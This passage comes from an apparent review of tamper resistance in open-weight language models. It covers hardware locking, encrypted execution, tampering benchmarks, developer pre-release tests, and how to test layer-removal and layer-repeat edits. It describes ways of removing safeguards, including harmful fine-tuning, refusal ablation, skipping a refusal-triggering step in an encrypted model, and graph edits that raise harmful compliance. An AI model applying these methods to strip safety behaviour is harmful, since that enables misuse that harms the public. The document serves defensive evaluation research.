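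The main drawback is delay, because the device and the server have to communicate for every new token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, communication adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. Hiding more layers makes the model harder to rebuild, but it also moves more of the computation to the developer.

### Locking a model to hardware

Hardware locking ties a model to specific, secure chips. The developer distributes encrypted weights. When the software starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. The developer's server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the hash belongs to an approved program. The decrypted weights then stay in protected memory.

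This could block all five kinds of graph edit, as well as fine-tuning, if the hash covers everything that determines how the model runs, including settings such as the number of loops or experts. The lock does not stop someone from jailbreaking the approved model with a prompt.

The method is vulnerable because the user has physical possession of the chip. If one person extracts the weights from one device, they can publish them, and the copies will run anywhere. A flaw in the approved program could have the same effect. Casper and colleagues also consider the need for specialised hardware a serious barrier, especially for smaller developers, and expect the method to suit only niche uses.

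### Running an encrypted model

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(4) and E(2) are encrypted forms of 4 and 2, the computer can combine them into E(6) without learning any of the three values. This is usually done for privacy, so that a user can send encrypted data to a company's model. For open models, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer releases an encrypted model and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. The developer would also need to keep the decryption key private, because a user who had it could decrypt the weights.

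Encryption hides the numbers but not necessarily the order of operations, so on its own it may not prevent graph edits. In the toy network from the first section, layer 2 raises *a* from 4 to 6, and the network declines requests when *a* ends above 5. A user who runs an encrypted version can skip that addition and continue with E(4), which is equally valid. The developer would then decrypt an answer instead of a refusal. To prevent this, the developer could demand a cryptographic proof that the user ran every step, which would add more computation. Alternatively, the developer could check prompts before encrypting them and answers after decrypting them, in which case the safeguard is an ordinary filter on the developer's server.

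Speed is the larger obstacle. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can in practice handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* models are small by current standards, but they are roughly a hundred or more times larger than that.

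## Which edits safety evaluations test

Filtering, safety training and locked execution each depend on an assumption about what an owner can do to the model. A developer can test these assumptions before release by editing the model and measuring the effects. The main public test suites cover fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal states, but none covers graph edits.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

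*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these suites. It tests nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data. Two fine-tune it on harmless data, to imitate a developer who weakens a safeguard by accident. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal states while it runs.

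None of the nine attacks in TamperBench (Hossain and colleagues) changes which layers run or in what order. Some train LoRA adapters, but software can merge these into the weights, and the layers still run as before. TamperBench takes its definition of tampering from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which covers changes to weights and internal states. Removing a layer fits that definition because it is equivalent to a weight edit, but TamperBench does not include it.

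A weak defence can look strong if the attacker chooses poor fine-tuning settings. The researchers therefore ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 within this limit. In 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack combined harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Disturbing internal states had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. In smaller trials, two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as related 8-billion-parameter models.

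The 21 models include five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR, the defence that trains against simulated fine-tuning, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models. Four of the seven changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defence, while the final abstract states only that current defences largely fail.

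Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned by the researchers, reduced Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned scored below 0.82. Such a defence might help a deployer whose training data accidentally include a little harmful text, but it would not stop an attacker.

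### Following a model during fine-tuning

TamperBench scores a model at the end of an attack. A safeguard that lasts 400 steps and one that fails after 50 can reach the same final score, although the first costs an attacker more. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. All four of their attacks are forms of fine-tuning, mostly on biology texts. At each test they computed

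score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The overall result is in effect the average of safety times capability over the run.

A combined score should multiply safety and capability at each step before averaging over the run. If a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the run, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half, its safety and capability each average 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. Multiplying at each step gives 0 throughout, which is correct because the model was never safe and useful at the same time.

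The TAR version of Llama 3 came last, with an overall score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost the hazardous knowledge would guess, and its safety would be about 0.75. The TAR model probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions, and Hossain and colleagues also found that it often ignored the required answer format.

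Multiplying the error rate on biosecurity questions by the accuracy on general ones lowers a broken model's score, but readers still need both numbers to tell a broken model from an able one with no protection. A model that guesses on every question scores about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. An able, unprotected model that gets 70% of the biosecurity questions and 65% of the general ones right scores 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.20.

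Small differences in the ranking also mean little. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that a Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training beat the undefended baseline by 0.321 to 0.316. But the baseline was Llama 3.1, a different release, and changing the batch size of the attack moved its score by 0.022, more than four times the gap.

### Attacks that need no training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. It tests three models: Qwen3.5-9B; a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its pretraining; and a small Llama model with a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. Prompt attacks and ablation of refusal in the internal states both substantially raised the rate of harmful answers, including in models with safeguards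 meant to withstand fine-tuning.

These results agree with those of Kuo and colleagues, who also propose a partial remedy. They ablate refusal during safety training, much as DeepRefusal does, and combine this with an existing defence against fine-tuning. The combination made both kinds of attack less successful.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing every release at three levels: prompts, internal representations and weights. Graph edits would be a fourth level. Like prompt and representation attacks, they need no training, but a deployer may make them for reasons unrelated to safety, which is much less likely with a jailbreak prompt or an ablated refusal direction.

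Casper and colleagues note that pruning, merging models, lowering numerical precision and distillation can also weaken safety, but that no one has studied these changes adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. The tests of Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction now cover part of this, because their attackers remove neurons from defended models, but no one has yet tested the removal of whole layers in this way.

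### What developers report before a release

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues also chose ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from that year, one per organisation, and read their documentation. Six described some curation of training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, included tampering tests. These counts cover only what developers published, and some may have run tests they didn't report.

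The tests of gpt-oss consisted of malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes training the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. The resulting models performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time.

At least one later release came with similar tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* covers Inkling and Inkling-Small, which the company released in 2026. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and the company fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. These variants gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. The company concludes that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for open weights, and it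 based its decision to release the models on what they could do without refusals.

This approach makes graph edits less important for the most dangerous subjects. If a model with no refusals is acceptable, it doesn't matter which edit removes them. But the argument covers only the subjects the developer tested and depends on a comparison with other open models. Thinking Machines expects the balance to change as its models become more capable. The argument also doesn't help a deployer who relies on the refusals and needs to know whether a cheaper configuration keeps them.

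AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI directly limited the offensive hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and planned to publish the model's weights. If training only suppressed the ability, an edit might restore it, so this kind of limit needs tampering tests as much as refusals do.

Outsiders have little power to demand such tests. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, public capability rankings change within hours of a release, while developers run safety tests privately, by their own standards, and need not publish them. An American executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review before release, but its benchmarking process is classified, so the public may not learn which edits the review covers. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access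 to open-weight models, since tests that only submit prompts cannot assess the risks of modifying a model.

### How a destroyed model can look safe

Graph edits are hard to test because many of them ruin the model. A tester could check for this by giving a model 100 harmful prompts and 100 maths problems, removing several layers, and repeating the test.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
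|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers to harmful prompts | 100 | 10 |
| Refusals | 90 | 4 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 6 |
| Harmful share of all answers | 10% | 6% |
| Harmful share of coherent answers | 10% | 60% |
| Maths problems solved | 75 | 2 |

A tester who counts only harmful answers will report that the edit made the model safer, while one who counts only refusals will report that it removed the safeguard. The 60% figure sounds worst, but it is based on only ten answers. The number of coherent answers and the maths score show that the model can hardly write, so the safety figures reveal little about its willingness to help.

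In practice, tests can overstate either a model's safety or its danger. The TAR model in TamperTest looked safe partly because it could not answer questions. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability a model could lose and selected only for harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. The selected model scored high on harmfulness but may have been unable to give much practical help.

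### What a sound test of graph edits would need

A test should first cover every depth the model supports. This means every loop count for a looped model, every number of experts an operator can reasonably set for a mixture-of-experts model, and every skipping threshold for a model with a router. Testing only the two ends of the range can miss problems between them. In the independent test of the base Ouro-1.4B, harmful answers were about as common with one loop as with four, but much more common with two.

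An ordinary dense model is designed to run only at full depth, so the tester has to choose which edits to test. A 32-layer model allows 95 basic edits: 32 ways to remove one layer, 32 ways to repeat one and 31 ways to swap two neighbours. TamperBench already runs 360 trials per model, 320 of which involve training, so testing this basic set would take less compute than the tests researchers run now. It would also need little new software, because a model with a missing or repeated layer can be saved as an ordinary model file, which TamperBench accepts.

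For each result, testers should check that the answers are coherent and report the share that passed. The loop study's filter for repetitive text is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't catch fluent answers that don't address the prompt, so people should also read a sample of the answers that the judge marked as harmful. The test should also include harmless prompts, to detect a model that refuses everything.

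Limiting how much capability an edit can lose keeps the test focused on edits that someone would want to use. Some graph edits stay within TamperBench's 10% limit on at least one ability. For example, FlexiDepth lost about 7% of the original Llama model's maths accuracy, but gave unsafe answers much more often.

The choice of benchmark matters more for graph edits than for fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues justify relying on MMLU-Pro because when its score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, maths and coding also fell that much in 79–89% of cases. This doesn't show that those abilities are preserved whenever the MMLU-Pro score is. They may not be after layer removal, since pruned models often do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when they have to write out an answer. The limit on capability loss should therefore apply to written tasks as well.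 It should also be measured against the undefended model, because if the defence has already ruined the model, an edited version could stay within the limit and still be nearly useless.

With a strict cut-off, a single question can also change the result. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 93 of 120 maths problems with four loops and 83 with two, a loss of 10.8%. One more correct answer with two loops would have brought the loss within 10%, and the jump in harmful compliance would then have counted as successful tampering. Testers can avoid this problem by using more questions and reporting harmfulness at several limits. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their limit from 10% to 20%, some models became noticeably more harmful.

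The attacker must choose the edit after the developer has finished the defence. Otherwise the developer can move refusal from the parts the test removes to other parts where it is just as fragile, as probably happened with DeepRefusal at its weaker settings. For edits to layers, the tester should repeat the search for damaging edits on each defended model and report how many edits the search tried, because a longer search may find a damaging edit that a shorter one missed.

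Testing many edits and selecting the most harmful one tends to overstate that edit's effect. If 40 edits all leave a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 10%, and the tester tries each on 100 prompts, the highest measured rate will be about 17% on average, by chance. The tester should therefore retest the selected edit on prompts not used in the search.

The last requirement is to combine edits with a little fine-tuning, because an owner can do both and the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. For example, the inserted layers that made RepNoise easy to defeat had no effect on the model's answers until fine-tuning began. A sound comparison needs the edit alone, the same fine-tuning alone, and the two together in both orders. Measuring every few fine-tuning steps, as TamperTest does, would show how much training the edit saves.

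The fine-tuning should include harmless data as well as harmful data, to cover deployers who heal a pruned model.
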